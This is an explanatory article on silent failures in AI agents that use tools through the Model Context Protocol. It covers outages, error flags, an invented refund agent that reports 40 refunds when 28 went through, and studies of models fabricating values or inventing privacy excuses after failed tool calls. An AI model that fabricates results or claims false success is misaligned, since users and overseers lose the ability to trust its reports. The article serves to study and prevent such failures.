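# Silent Failure in Tool-Using AI Agents: How Tool Outages Come to Look Like Completed Work

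## What a silent failure is, and how agents reach their tools

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action and other software carries it out. Agents query databases, edit files, book travel and move money through tools, which are functions the model can request by name. Most tools depend on an outside service, such as a payments company or a document store, and those services sometimes go down. When a service is down, a conventional program usually stops or logs an error, but an agent can keep going and end by saying that everything is finished. A silent failure is a run in which the agent leaves work undone, or does it using bad data, and neither the agent nor the system around it reports the problem.

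### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It cannot open a network connection or issue a refund, so the software around it, called the harness, carries out such actions. The harness first gives the model the user's request, some standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of tools, with a description of each tool and the inputs it takes. The model responds with either ordinary prose or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, the material the model works from when it produces its next output. This cycle repeats, and a long task may take dozens of rounds. When the model replies without requesting a tool, the loop ends, and that last reply is the report the user reads.

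Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, write the same steps as functions. Given a query *q*, a system prompt *s* and a set of tools *T*, the model picks a tool *τ* and builds a call *c*. The tool returns a payload, *z* = *τ*(*c*). The model then writes its response *y* from *q*, *s*, *c* and *z*. These inputs don't include the actual state of the outside system, so if a payments provider is down, that fact can reach *y* only through *z*. Suppose two agents make the same refund call from the same query and system prompt, and get back the same payload, but only one refund goes through. Without another call to check, neither model can tell whether its refund succeeded.

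An agent's final report is weak evidence of what happened. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) treats the log of tool calls, which the harness writes as the calls run, as the record of an agent's actions, rather than the prose around them. The model writes the report afterwards from whatever is in its context, and nothing there marks false statements as false.

### Hosts, clients, servers and what lies behind them

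Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call tools offered by separate servers. Announcing a major revision in July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build MCP software. Automated builds inflate download counts, but the protocol is clearly in wide use.

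The specification's *Architecture* page (Model Context Protocol, 2026) defines three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application the user runs, such as Claude Code or Visual Studio Code (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture overview*). It manages the connection to the model and does the harness's work. The host creates a separate client for each server it uses, and each client communicates only with its own server. The protocol server offers the tools and passes each call on to whatever is behind it, such as files on the same machine, a database or another company's systems. MCP governs the messages between client and server, but not the service behind the server. The specification provides a way to report that a service has failed, but the server's developer has to write the code that uses it.

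A refund request goes from the model to the client, from the client to the protocol server as a message with the tool's name and arguments, and from there to the payments company. The answer comes back the same way. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) illustrates the format with a weather tool. The request gives New York as the location, and the result contains a short text reporting 72°F and partly cloudy skies, along with an error flag set to false. Results can also carry images, audio or structured data, though the specification recommends including a text copy of anything structured. The model receives the weather text but can't check the temperature itself or see the server's code, so it can't distinguish a reading from a minute ago from one from yesterday unless the server adds a timestamp.

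The protocol keeps its parts separate for good security reasons. Each server receives only the context it needs and cannot see into other servers, while the full conversation stays with the host. This separation also scatters the evidence of a failure. The payments company has the record of which refunds it issued. The protocol server has the company's replies but never receives the agent's closing message. The host has the closing message, but its only information about the refunds is what the server passed back. Since the July 2026 revision, the protocol has also had no sessions. Each request is independent, and a server that needs to link one call to the next must issue an identifier for the model to repeat.

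### Outages are ordinary

A dependency outage is a period when a service that an agent's tools rely on is unreachable, degraded or returning unusable data. On 30 August 2026, Notion, which makes a workspace for documents and databases, announced that some MCP tool calls in its Notion AI assistant were failing. *Outage in Notion* (2026), by IsDown, a company that collects status notices, lists the incident as minor and about 6.7 hours long. Only some calls failed, so an agent could have made one call successfully and had the next one fail.

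Earlier that month, an update to Notion's protocol server broke chat and agents in Dovetail, another company's product, for about 5.4 hours. IsDown's *Notion MCP connector unavailable in Chat and Agents* (2026) reports that users were advised to switch the connector off in the meantime.

An outage can happen without producing any errors. During an incident in April 2026, Notion reported on its status page that Notion MCP could not query Notion databases. Notion AI and Custom Agents had mostly recovered by then, but Notion said they "may get less complete answers". Pingoru's *Notion AI Queries* (2026) dates the first notice to 2 April and the resolution to 7 April. An incomplete answer is harder for an agent to handle than a refused connection because it still looks like an answer.

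Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has also had incidents. *Unable to connect to MCP (Connectors), API Tools* (2025) reports a connection failure on 4 September 2025 that lasted 55 minutes from first notice to resolution, and *Elevated errors for MCP calls* (2026) reports a 16-minute period of elevated errors on 26 March 2026. We can't calculate an outage rate from five notices, but they are enough to show that agent designers should plan for outages. MCP lets a server notify clients when its tools become temporarily unavailable, but clients must have subscribed to these messages, and MCP describes their delivery as best effort.

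### An invented example: forty refunds

A fictional shop runs an agent every night to pay out refunds. One night the agent has 40 refunds of $50 each to issue, and it makes one call every 10 seconds. The payments provider is down for calls 13 to 24, about two minutes. The agent works through the whole list and reports 40 refunds issued and $2,000 paid.

| Calls | Payments provider | Refunds issued | Money paid |
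|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | up | 12 | $600 |
| 13–24 | down | 0 | $0 |
| 25–40 | up | 16 | $800 |
| Actual total | | 28 | $1,400 |
| Agent's report | | 40 | $2,000 |

Twelve customers are each still owed $50 that the shop believes it has paid. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but nobody is watching a run in the middle of the night. Even if someone approved a refund beforehand, that would not show whether it went through.

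The story doesn't include what the protocol server returned for those twelve calls. It may have returned a timeout message each time, which would be a signalled failure because the response indicates that the call failed. Or it may have returned a success status with an empty body. That would be an unsignalled failure, where the response looks successful but the content is missing, partial, stale or wrong. Kraishan calls signalled failures loud and unsignalled ones quiet. The same two-minute outage can produce either kind, depending on the server's code.

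Sethi and colleagues count a payload as failed when it contains no valid and usable data for the query at hand, regardless of its status field. A list of the first few refunds is therefore a fine answer to a request for one recent refund but a failed answer to the question of how many were issued. Some failed payloads are visibly broken. One of their examples returns the string #Zx!! as an account balance, with a status of "ok". Others are harder to detect. Kraishan's quiet fault can change a number by 20 to 60 percent without changing its type or format, so the error may not be detectable from the payload alone.

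### Fabrication, honest failure and false success

An agent can report falsely after an error message or truthfully after a blank payload, so its behaviour needs its own terms. Fabrication is stating as fact a result that no tool output supports. An agent that receives the #Zx!! balance and reports $4,182.30 has fabricated a result. Sethi and colleagues also count it as fabrication when an agent passes on #Zx!! as the actual balance.

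In an honest failure, the agent does not finish the task and reports that it didn't. In the refund case, it would report 28 refunds issued, 12 failed and $600 still owing. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) argue in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* that how a deployed agent fails matters as much as whether it fails. Someone using the agent's output can act on an admission that the data were unavailable, but an invented figure gives them no reason to act.

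Researchers define honest failure differently. For Sethi and colleagues, declining to answer is not enough, because an agent can still mislead the user about why it has no answer. For example, it might say it cannot access account balances when it has a tool for looking them up and that tool has just returned garbage. Kaynar and colleagues are more lenient and count runs that produce no answer at all as honest failures. Rates of honest failure from different experiments are therefore hard to compare.

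False success is a claim that a task is complete when the state of the system shows that it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, while the database has no record of either. A crash or a handover to a human would have alerted someone, but this customer thinks the matter is settled and never receives the refund. The shop's agent makes the same kind of false claim twelve times.

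### Two definitions, and the question of intent

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, use "silent failure" in a narrower sense. They audited tools in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents, and traced most of the failures they confirmed to points upstream of the agent. Their definition has three parts:

1. The tool call appears successful.
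2. The information that comes back is insufficient for the task, for instance because it is incomplete, altered or ambiguous.
3. Nothing adequately discloses the limitation to the user or agent downstream.

In their example, an interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent presents them as "the records". They treat the failure as a property of the whole chain from agent to underlying tool, because each link can work as its builder intended while the result is still misleading.

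The refund run can meet one definition without meeting the other. If calls 13 to 24 returned a success status but no refund number, the run meets all three of Singh and colleagues' conditions. If they returned timeout messages and the agent still reported 40 refunds, the run fails the first condition, because those calls did not appear successful. The run is a false success in both cases, because Advani's test compares only the agent's closing claim with the state of the system. The test would therefore also catch an agent that never made the calls.

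That makes false success the broader idea for work that is supposed to change something. But it requires a claim of completion and a state to check the claim against, so it fits poorly when the agent only reads data, as in the example of the 1,000 records. The database there is correct, and the harm is that someone mistakes a tenth of the data for all of it. Silent failure in the wide sense, where work is left undone or done on bad data and the problem goes unreported, covers both cases.

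Neither definition requires an intent to deceive. Singh and colleagues call these failures silent because the user or the agent is unaware of them, and an agent cannot conceal a gap it has not detected. Advani suggests viewing false success as a form of hallucination, in which a language model produces plausible but false statements, but one triggered by the agent's own tool outputs and surroundings. Sethi and colleagues call fabrications and false excuses together "dishonest", but they assign that label by comparing the response with the payload and the tool's declared purpose, so a lie and a mistake with the same wording would get the same label. An agent that read twelve error messages and hid them on purpose would count as a false success, just like one that lost track of which refunds had gone through.

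## How an outage becomes an apparently valid tool result

When a payments provider is down, the protocol server that calls it gets a refused connection, an error status or no response. The server, the client and the harness each turn what they receive into a new message before the result reaches the model. If any of them leaves out the part that marked the failure, the result no longer shows the outage.

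### Three forms of answer

MCP messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for sending requests and answers as JSON, which is a text format made of names and values. Every request has an ID. The answer repeats that ID and holds either a `result` or an `error`. Under the revision of 28 July 2026, a normal answer to the twelfth refund in the fictional shop could look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
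  "id": 12,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Refunded $50.00. Refund ID: re_7Q12" }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

Now suppose the provider refuses the connection for call 13. The server can report this as a tool execution error, which is an ordinary result with `isError` set to true:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 13,
  "result": {
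    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "No refund issued: payments provider refused the connection." }
    ],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

Or it can send a protocol error, which has an `error` object in place of the result:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 13,
  "error": { "code": -32603, "message": "Internal error" }
}
```

The tool execution error still has a `resultType` of "complete". Model Context Protocol's *Overview* defines that value to mean that the request completed successfully, but "request" here refers to the exchange of messages, not the refund. A programmer who reads `resultType` as the refund's status will count call 13 as done.

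The Model Context Protocol's page on tools lists API failures, invalid inputs and business logic errors as tool execution errors (an API is the interface through which one program uses another). It lists unknown tools, malformed requests and server errors as protocol errors. An unreachable payments provider is an API failure, so it belongs in a result with the error flag, while a breakdown of the protocol server itself is a server error and belongs in the `error` object.

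Whether a failure is reported as a tool execution error or a protocol error affects whether the model learns of it. Clients SHOULD give tool execution errors to the model and MAY give it protocol errors. In technical standards, SHOULD means a recommendation that a developer can set aside for a good reason, and MAY means optional, so clients are not required to tell the model about either kind of error.

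Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, part of the documentation for the official TypeScript development kit, describes a protocol error as a response "the model never sees". The kit raises the error as an exception in the host application's code. The specification allows the host's developer to copy the message into the model's context, but that takes extra code.

### SEP-1303 and the errors that models could not read

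MCP's maintainers have already reclassified input validation errors from protocol errors to tool execution errors so that models could read them. The proposal, SEP-1303, *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), pointed to an ambiguity in the specification of the time, which listed "invalid arguments" as protocol errors and "invalid input data" as tool execution errors. Server developers had to guess which category covered, say, a departure date in the past.

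The proposal's example is a flight-booking tool that rejects past dates. The tool's description can specify that the date be written as day, month and year, but not that it must be in the future. According to fredericbarthelet, the code editor Cursor typically filled in 2024 when a user gave only a day and a month. It then sent the same call three times, because the client didn't pass the explanation for the rejection to the model. If the server puts the explanation, including today's date, in the result, the model can correct the call.

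The change was adopted, and by the November 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025) listed input validation errors among the tool execution errors. The proposal includes no measurements of completion rates, so the Cursor anecdote is its only evidence that the change would raise them. The mechanism is hard to dispute, though, since a model can't act on a message it doesn't receive.

For outages, it matters more that SEP-1303 left server errors classified as protocol errors. If the shop's protocol server runs out of memory during call 13, the failure is reported as a protocol error, which the client need not pass on to the model.

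### What a missing flag means

The official Model Context Protocol schema makes the `isError` field optional and defines its default: "If not set, this is assumed to be false". A result without the field therefore counts as a success. Clients must also treat a missing `resultType`, which older servers don't send, as "complete". Both defaults are convenient because most calls succeed, and the specification's examples of structured results omit `isError`. But if a server's code catches a failure and returns a result without `isError`, the server has reported a success, whether or not its developer meant it to.

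The schema places few constraints on the rest of the result. The `content` field must be a list, but the list can be empty. The optional `structuredContent` field holds data for programs to read and can contain any JSON value, including null.

A tool's developer can constrain results further with an output schema, a formal description of the fields that a structured result must have. If a tool has one, the specification requires the server to return results that conform to it and recommends that the client check them. This protects against missing fields much better than against wrong values. The specification's example schema for a weather tool requires a temperature, a description of conditions and a humidity reading. A null temperature would fail the check, but yesterday's temperature would pass. The other example schema describes a list of users, and an empty list satisfies it.

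The TypeScript kit skips the output check for any result with `isError` set to true. This is useful during an outage because a refund tool whose schema requires a refund ID can leave the ID out when it reports that no refund was made.

### Refund call 13 comes back "ok"

In the shop's run, call 13 returned neither kind of error. Its answer was this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 13,
  "result": {
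    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "{\"status\": \"ok\"}" }
    ],
    "structuredContent": { "status": "ok" },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The message has the right ID, a result instead of an error, a type that marks it as completed, and an error flag set to false. The only trace of the outage is that call 13 lacks a refund ID, which call 12 had. A reader would notice the problem only if they knew that a real refund always comes with an ID. Experiments are needed to show whether a model notices it.

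An output schema could have caught this failure by listing `refund_id` as a required field. The server would then have broken a binding rule by sending this result, and a client that checked results would have rejected it. If the schema required only `status`, the result would have passed the check. A developer who first built the tool against a payments service that was always up might never have considered the difference between the two schemas.

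### What the server can lose

The "ok" has to come from somewhere, and the protocol server is the likeliest place, because its developer decides how to translate the provider's replies. Sometimes a few lines of defensive code are enough to hide an outage. The TypeScript kit catches any exception that a tool's code throws and converts it into a result with `isError` set to true and the exception's message as the text. A developer who writes no error handling at all therefore gets a signalled failure. In the following invented code, for a tool that looks up past refunds, the developer has added some:

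```ts
async ({ orderId }) => {
  try {
    return asResult(await payments.findRefunds(orderId));
  } catch {
    return asResult([]);  // provider unreachable
  }
}
```

The `catch` block keeps the tool from failing, but it returns an empty list both when an order has no refunds and when the server couldn't look up the order. During an outage, an agent that checks for an earlier refund before paying would find none and pay, perhaps for the second time. Returning null would be slightly better, since null is seldom a real answer to such a question, but it wouldn't indicate that there was an outage either.

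Other servers keep a copy of the last good answer and return it when the service is down. This is often the right design for a product catalogue, but for refunds, a copy from before the outage omits everything that has happened since. The July revision of Model Context Protocol (2026) made a freshness field, `ttlMs`, compulsory on lists of tools and several other kinds of result, but not on tool call results. A server can attach an optional `lastModified` time to an item of content, but a server that silently falls back on its cache has probably not done so.

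An outage can also cut an answer short. Suppose there were 28 refunds last night and the shop's morning check asks for all of them, but the provider supplies 25 to a page and goes down after the first page. If the server returns the page it has, the agent gets 25 complete, correct records and a total that is $150 too low. MCP's own lists include a `nextCursor` field when there may be more to fetch. Tool call results have no standard field for this, so the server's developer has to add one or state in the result's text that there may be more.

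The hardest case to fix in the server is a request that the provider accepts but never carries out. tianpan.co's *When Tools Lie* (2026) calls this "acceptance-as-success". The provider queues the request and immediately returns a success status, and a separate program, the worker, is supposed to carry it out later. If the worker is down, the agent still receives an "ok", which confirms only that the refund request was queued. This could well be how call 13 got its answer.

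*MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026) describes an MCP extension called Tasks, which lets a server answer a tool call with a handle that the client uses to track an unfinished job. Extensions are opt-in, and without Tasks, a server that passes on a queued request will most likely send a normal result marked "complete".

### Three successes and no update

A tool can also carry out part of a request and report success for the whole. Traub describes a first-hand case in *How a subtle MCP server bug almost cost me $230 a month*, written for AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Traub had built an agent to sort and annotate tasks in a project management system, which it reached through an MCP server. The agent called the server's `update_task` tool with a `custom_fields` parameter, got a success response, and found the fields unchanged. It tried twice more, first with a different format, and got the same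 result both times.

The agent then checked its access rights and bypassed the protocol server with a direct request, which worked. It eventually found that only a different tool, `create_batch_request`, could change custom fields. The input schema for `update_task` had no parameter for them, and the tool dropped the one the agent sent, updated everything else and reported success. MCP servers must validate their inputs, but that requirement alone doesn't prevent this failure, because JSON Schema, the language in which tools describe those inputs, accepts unlisted parameters unless the developer forbids them.

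Traub's logs contain 16 such attempts across 7 tasks, because every new instance of the agent started without knowing about the workaround. Each failed attempt used about 93,000 tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for), which cost about $0.47 with the Claude Opus model in use. At 2.3 attempts per task, the cost was $1.08 per task. The monthly figure in the title multiplies this by ten tasks a day and 22 working days, assuming that every task needs a custom field and nobody ever tells the agent which tool to use. The logged counts are better evidence than the projection, but they come from a single user's workflow.

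No service was down in this case, and the agent eventually discovered the failures because it looked at the task again after each update. The refund agent goes straight from one order to the next, so if it received a similar response, it would have no occasion to discover that anything was missing.

### What the client can lose

Even if the server sets `isError` to true for call 13, the client can still miss the failure, most easily by checking only the HTTP status. Remote protocol servers respond over HTTP, where status 200 means that a request succeeded. A tool execution error is a valid JSON-RPC result, so it also arrives with status 200.

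The HTTP status may be unable to reflect the outcome. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a server can answer with a stream that carries progress messages first and the result last. HTTP sends the status at the start of a response, so in a stream the 200 goes out before the tool has finished. A client that checks only the status will treat calls 12 and 13 alike. To find out what happened to the refund, it has to check whether the body holds a result or an error, read the flag, and then examine the content.

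Software between the client and server can also miss the error. The July revision requires clients to copy each call's method and tool name into HTTP headers so that gateways can route requests without reading their bodies. These headers describe only the request. The error flag is in the response body, so a gateway that reads only headers and status codes won't detect it.

Even when a client reads the flag correctly, the harness can drop it when writing the result into the model's context. The TypeScript kit's documentation recommends putting recovery advice in an error's text, because the model has only the text to work with. If a server returns an empty list as the text with `isError` set to true, and the harness copies only the text, the model gets just an empty list.

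When a protocol error occurs, the host's code receives an exception, and its developer has to choose what the model gets in place of a result. If the developer logs the exception and passes on a blank, the model gets no sign that the call failed. The same choice arises when the protocol server is unreachable. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, the TypeScript kit rejects a connection attempt during a network outage with a specific type of error. The host's developer can see that error, but it reaches the model only if the host passes it on.

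### Tools that vanish, and tools that stay on the list

Some outages never produce a failed call because the tool is no longer there to call. Clients request a list of tools from each server, which returns those currently available. This list can change over time or be empty. It comes with a `ttlMs` field, which gives the number of milliseconds for which the client should treat its copy as current. One of the schema's examples sets it to 300,000 (five minutes).

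The shop's outage lasts only two. If the client fetched the list just before call 13, the refund tool stays on it for the whole outage. The model then keeps calling a tool whose provider is down, and the results it receives depend on how the server reports the failures.

The opposite case is worse for the shop. Suppose the server withdraws the refund tool during the outage and the client fetches a new list just after call 13. The client can use that list for five minutes, or 30 calls at one every 10 seconds, which is longer than the rest of the run. The provider is back by call 25, but the model has no refund tool for any of the 27 orders left after call 13. If the model requests the tool during the outage anyway, because it used it a minute earlier, the server returns "unknown tool". This is a protocol error, so the model may never receive it.

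A client that subscribes to change notifications can shorten this gap by fetching a new list as soon as it is notified. The official Python kit also sets the lifetime to zero by default, as Model Context Protocol's *mcp types* shows, so every list is stale on arrival and a client may fetch it again whenever it needs it. The five-minute gap arises only where a server's developer has chosen a long lifetime, typically to reduce traffic.

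### A timeout on a write leaves the outcome unknown

When a read such as a weather request times out, it has clearly failed, and the client has lost some time but can ask again. A refund is a write, which changes something in the outside system, so if the request times out, the client can't tell whether the refund went through.

| What happened to the refund request | Refund issued? | What the client observes |
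|---|---|---|
| It never reached the provider | No | Timeout |
| The provider acted on it, but the reply came too late | Yes | Timeout |
| The provider was still working when the client gave up | Possibly, later | Timeout |

Under Model Context Protocol's cancellation rules, the uncertainty lasts until someone checks. The protocol recommends that clients set a time limit on every request, and that they cancel the request and stop waiting once the limit passes. A server that receives the cancellation should stop work, but it may ignore the message if the work is already finished or can't be cancelled. The client should ignore any response that arrives after it cancels, even one that would show whether the customer got the money.

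Over HTTP, the client cancels a request by closing the stream on which it is waiting for the answer. A dropped connection has the same effect, because the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. The client can't reconnect and resume the stream, because the July revision doesn't support it. Even a quick cancellation reaches only the protocol server. If that server has already forwarded the refund to the payments company, whether the refund can still be stopped depends on the server's code and the company's interface.

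The model also may not learn that a timeout occurred. The time limit expires in the client's own software, so there is no server message to pass on. The specification does not yet assign a standard error code to such local failures, and each development kit reports them differently.

If all twelve refund calls during the outage timed out, the shop's agent has evidence of only 28 refunds. The true number could be anywhere from 28 to 40, worth $1,400 to $2,000. The agent would have no support for reporting either that twelve refunds failed or that forty were issued. To report honestly, it would have to list the twelve as unknown or look them up.

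Retrying without checking whether the original calls went through is risky. If the agent repeats all twelve calls once the provider is back, and all the repeats go through, the shop will have issued between 40 and 52 refunds and may have overpaid by up to $600. Tools can carry a hint that repeating a call does no further harm, but the schema does not guarantee that such hints are accurate, and if the hint is missing, repeating the call may be unsafe. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that protection against repeated actions "is not directly enforced by MCP". The usual protection is an idempotency key, which the payments company has to support.

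### How often, and in which layer: the ToolUniverse audit

These conversion points are hard to count. The best figures so far come from Singh and colleagues' September 2026 audit of ToolUniverse, but they concern standing gaps in tools more than outages. Each tool in the collection has a wrapper, code that passes the agent's request to a scientific database's API and returns the answer. The wrapper does the same job as the protocol server in the shop example.

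The auditors drew a random sample of 63 databases and other resources. An AI agent running Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, read each one's documentation, release notes and reported bugs, looking for conflicts, such as a field that the website displays but the API omits. It turned every suspected gap into a concrete query. A second agent, on the still smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, ran the queries through ToolUniverse. If the first run showed the suspected failure, the auditors ran four more queries aimed at the same gap; otherwise they ran two more. Two of the authors then checked by hand 198 test cases covering 15 of the resources.

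The 91 confirmed failures made up 46 percent of the cases. In seven of the 15 resources, more than half of the test cases failed. The most common problem was missing data or fields, with 38 occurrences, followed by problems with searching, filtering or ranking, with 20. Only four occurrences involved error handling or false declarations of success.

Of the 91 failures, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper, together 85 percent of the total. The rest include limits of the database, misreadings by the agent and three cases that the auditors couldn't place. In one wrapper failure, a search of EMDB, a databank of molecular structures with more than 61,000 entries, could return at most 1,000 rows. In another case, the tool for ClinicalTrials.gov returned a success status and an empty set of outcomes for a trial whose web page shows that no results have been posted. Like the empty list from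 the shop's `catch` block, this response could easily lead an agent to conclude that the trial found nothing.

The auditors tested places where they already suspected a gap, so the 46 percent is not the rate at which scientific tools fail, and they warn against treating the proportions as representative. The paper describes the 15 resources in one place as a random selection and in another as chosen for their documented candidate failures. The split between layers also depends on this search for candidates. An AI agent that compares one piece of documentation with another will mostly find differences between a website, its API and a wrapper, and is less likely to predict how a model will misread an answer.

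The 77 confirmed cases in the API and wrapper layers show that valid-looking results can lose information before any model reads them. A stronger model wouldn't have restored the missing fields, though it might have suspected that something was missing. A wrapper's developer can restore a field that the wrapper drops, but can only add a warning if the API never supplies the field.

An audit of this design would tend to miss outages because the auditors relied on repeated runs to confirm gaps. The gaps it found were present on every run. If a database had returned empty lists for two minutes during the first query and worked normally during later ones, the empty results would have looked like a false alarm.

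## What models notice when a tool fails with and without an error message

Experiments with deliberately broken tools show that whether a model reports a failure depends largely on whether the tool signals it. Models react to most explicit errors, but they often accept bad data that comes with a success status.

### The broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator's output. They had altered every output by changing a digit, shifting the size of the number or flipping its sign, and had not marked any of the outputs as wrong. For example, the output for (2 + 3) × 5 might be 21, 205 or −25.

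With the broken calculator, the models' accuracy fell as much as 47 percent below their best without a tool. They tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it. A one-line warning that the tool could make mistakes helped most of them but did not eliminate the problem.

Sun and colleagues then set an easier task, mixing in 300 correct outputs and asking the models only to accept or reject each output. Without any warning, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were right 92 percent of the time and Command-R, a smaller model, 62 percent, where guessing would give 50. The larger models caught most of the errors even on problems they had failed to solve. Evidently, a model can recognise a bad output when that is its only task and still use a similar one when it is working on something else.

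Whether the models caught an error depended more on how it looked than on its numerical size. They rejected outputs more often when more characters differed from the right answer, and much less often for answers above a million.

A calculator's output is also unusually easy for a model to check, because the model can redo the sum. Sun and colleagues tested a harder case in ALFRED, a simulated household in which an agent follows instructions. Two models that could read images had to accept or reject the outputs of an object detector and an action planner. Their best F1 scores were between 60 and 69 out of 100, where both missed cases and false alarms lower the score.

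### Questions the tool cannot answer

When an account balance lookup fails, a model can't work out the balance itself. Sethi and colleagues built their experiment around this situation. They wrote 1,024 test items covering 16 fictional domains, such as banking, inventory and medical results, and eight types of failure, with eight items for each combination. Every item requires an exact value that only the tool can supply. The model must call the tool on its first turn, may call it again on the next two, and can't call it after that. Every call returns the same unusable payload, so retrying never helps, and the only right answer is that the lookup failed.

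A second model, acting as judge, assigns each response one of four labels based on the question, the payload, the response itself and the tool's declared purpose.

| Label | What the response does | Dishonest? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Withholds the value, for a reason that the payload supports | No |
| Unfaithful refusal | Withholds the value, for a reason that the payload does not support, such as an invented privacy rule | Yes |
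| Hedged | Gives a value and warns that it may be unreliable | No |
| Fabrication | Gives a value without a warning | Yes |

If *F* is the number of fabrications, *U* the number of unfaithful refusals and *N* the number of trials, the dishonest rate is

*DR* = (*F* + *U*) / *N*

The main analysis uses 688 of the items and excludes the other 336, which are requests for something outside the tool's declared purpose. For those requests, a response that the model can't provide the value is accurate. The judge tended to mark such responses as unfaithful, but a human annotator disagreed with all ten of those labels in a sample.

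The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and lighter Google model. Under a deployment-style prompt, which told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned, it produced 96 fabrications and one unfaithful refusal, a dishonest rate of 14.10 percent. The rate differed greatly between failure types, each of which had 86 trials:

| Failure type | What the tool returned | Dishonest responses | Rate |
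|---|---|---|---|
| *Signalled* | | | |
| Server error | An error status with a server-error code | 0 | 0.0% |
| Timeout | An error status after the time limit | 0 | 0.0% |
| *Unsignalled* | | | |
| Truncated | A response cut off before the value | 3 | 3.5% |
| Empty | No usable data, such as null | 7 | 8.1% |
| Schema mismatch | A response without the needed field | 12 | 14.0% |
| Stale or expired | Outdated information or an unavailable value | 16 | 18.6% |
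| Corrupted | Malformed content, such as #Zx!! | 20 | 23.3% |
| Redacted | [REDACTED] in place of the value | 39 | 45.3% |

The overall rate of 14.10 percent depends on the mix of failures, a quarter of which were signalled. Among the unsignalled failures alone, the rate was 97 out of 516, or 18.8 percent. None of the 172 signalled failures led to a false report, but that doesn't prove that signalled failures never do. If the true rate were 1 percent and the trials were independent, a sample of that size would contain no false reports about one time in six. With a neutral prompt, the model did give one dishonest response to each kind of signalled failure.

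The payloads at the top and bottom of the table differ in content as well as in signal. The two error payloads carry an error status and contain nothing that could pass for an answer, while a redacted or corrupted payload has something where the answer should be. A fairer test of the signal compares the errors with the three unsignalled types in which the value is absent: truncated, empty and mismatched. These three types led to 22 dishonest responses in 258 trials (8.5 percent), and the errors led to none in 172. The signal still makes a difference, but much of the gap between 0.0 and 45.3 percent probably comes from models having something to copy.

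The redaction figure also needs careful interpretation, because passing on "[REDACTED]" counts as fabrication. A person would probably see that it was not a balance, although a program might store it as one. The model almost never expressed doubt when it passed on a bad value. Adding a warning would have moved such a response into the hedged category, which the judge used only once in 5,111 responses across the experiments.

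Sethi and colleagues repeated three prompt conditions on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. All three models fabricated, the smaller ones more often. Fabrication rates were higher with the deployment prompt than with the neutral one, by 17.5 percentage points for Gemini, 6.2 for gpt-oss-120b and 15.3 for gpt-oss-20b. Because these figures compare prompts rather than failure types, they are better evidence that fabrication is widespread than that an error status always prevents it. A separate experiment by Kaynar and colleagues supports the effect of the signal, since models admitted failure after outright denials but fabricated when given partial data.

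The judge is a weak point. It was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family as the main model, and Sethi and colleagues checked its labels against one person's on a sample of 30. The two agreed on 94.4 percent of the items within the tools' declared scope. That is reassuring about obvious cases, but the sample is too small to assess rare ones with much confidence.

### When "no data found" counts as fabrication

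The choice of labels can greatly change the result. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026), a study separate from the ToolUniverse audit, tested four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama 3) only on unsignalled failures: empty lists, null fields, malformed messages and partial records. Of 396 valid responses, 56.6 percent were fabrications by Singh's definition, three times the rate for unsignalled failures in Sethi and colleagues' main experiment.

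Much of that gap may come from how Singh treats an empty result. In one example, the user asks for a profile and the model answers that "there is no profile data available for user ID usr_4821". Singh counts this as a fabrication because the model presented a failed lookup as a finding. Singh counts another response, "unable to retrieve the profile", as honest.

The distinction matters because a user may conclude from the first answer that the customer doesn't exist. But an empty list can be a correct answer, as with the shop's refund lookup, so the model's reading was reasonable. The 56.6 percent therefore includes many cases in which the model took an ambiguous payload at face value, so it is not the rate at which models make up data.

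### Reactions in the middle of a task

When a tool fails, the agent is usually partway through a longer job. Kraishan tested this situation with 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use. The tasks run in simulated environments that keep track of their own state, including a file system, a trading interface and a travel booking service. Kraishan used six models, a reasoning model and an ordinary one from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

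Of the 1,920 trials, 384 had no fault. In the others, software between the agent and its tools was set to inject one fault: a timeout, an unavailable tool, an error rejecting a parameter name, or a corrupted value. The first three produced an explicit error, while the fourth let the call succeed. In 226 trials the fault never occurred, usually because the agent never called the affected tool, which left 1,694 trials to analyse.

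A judge model then read the tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge was not told whether there had been a fault.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A sound result | 306 | 26.8% |

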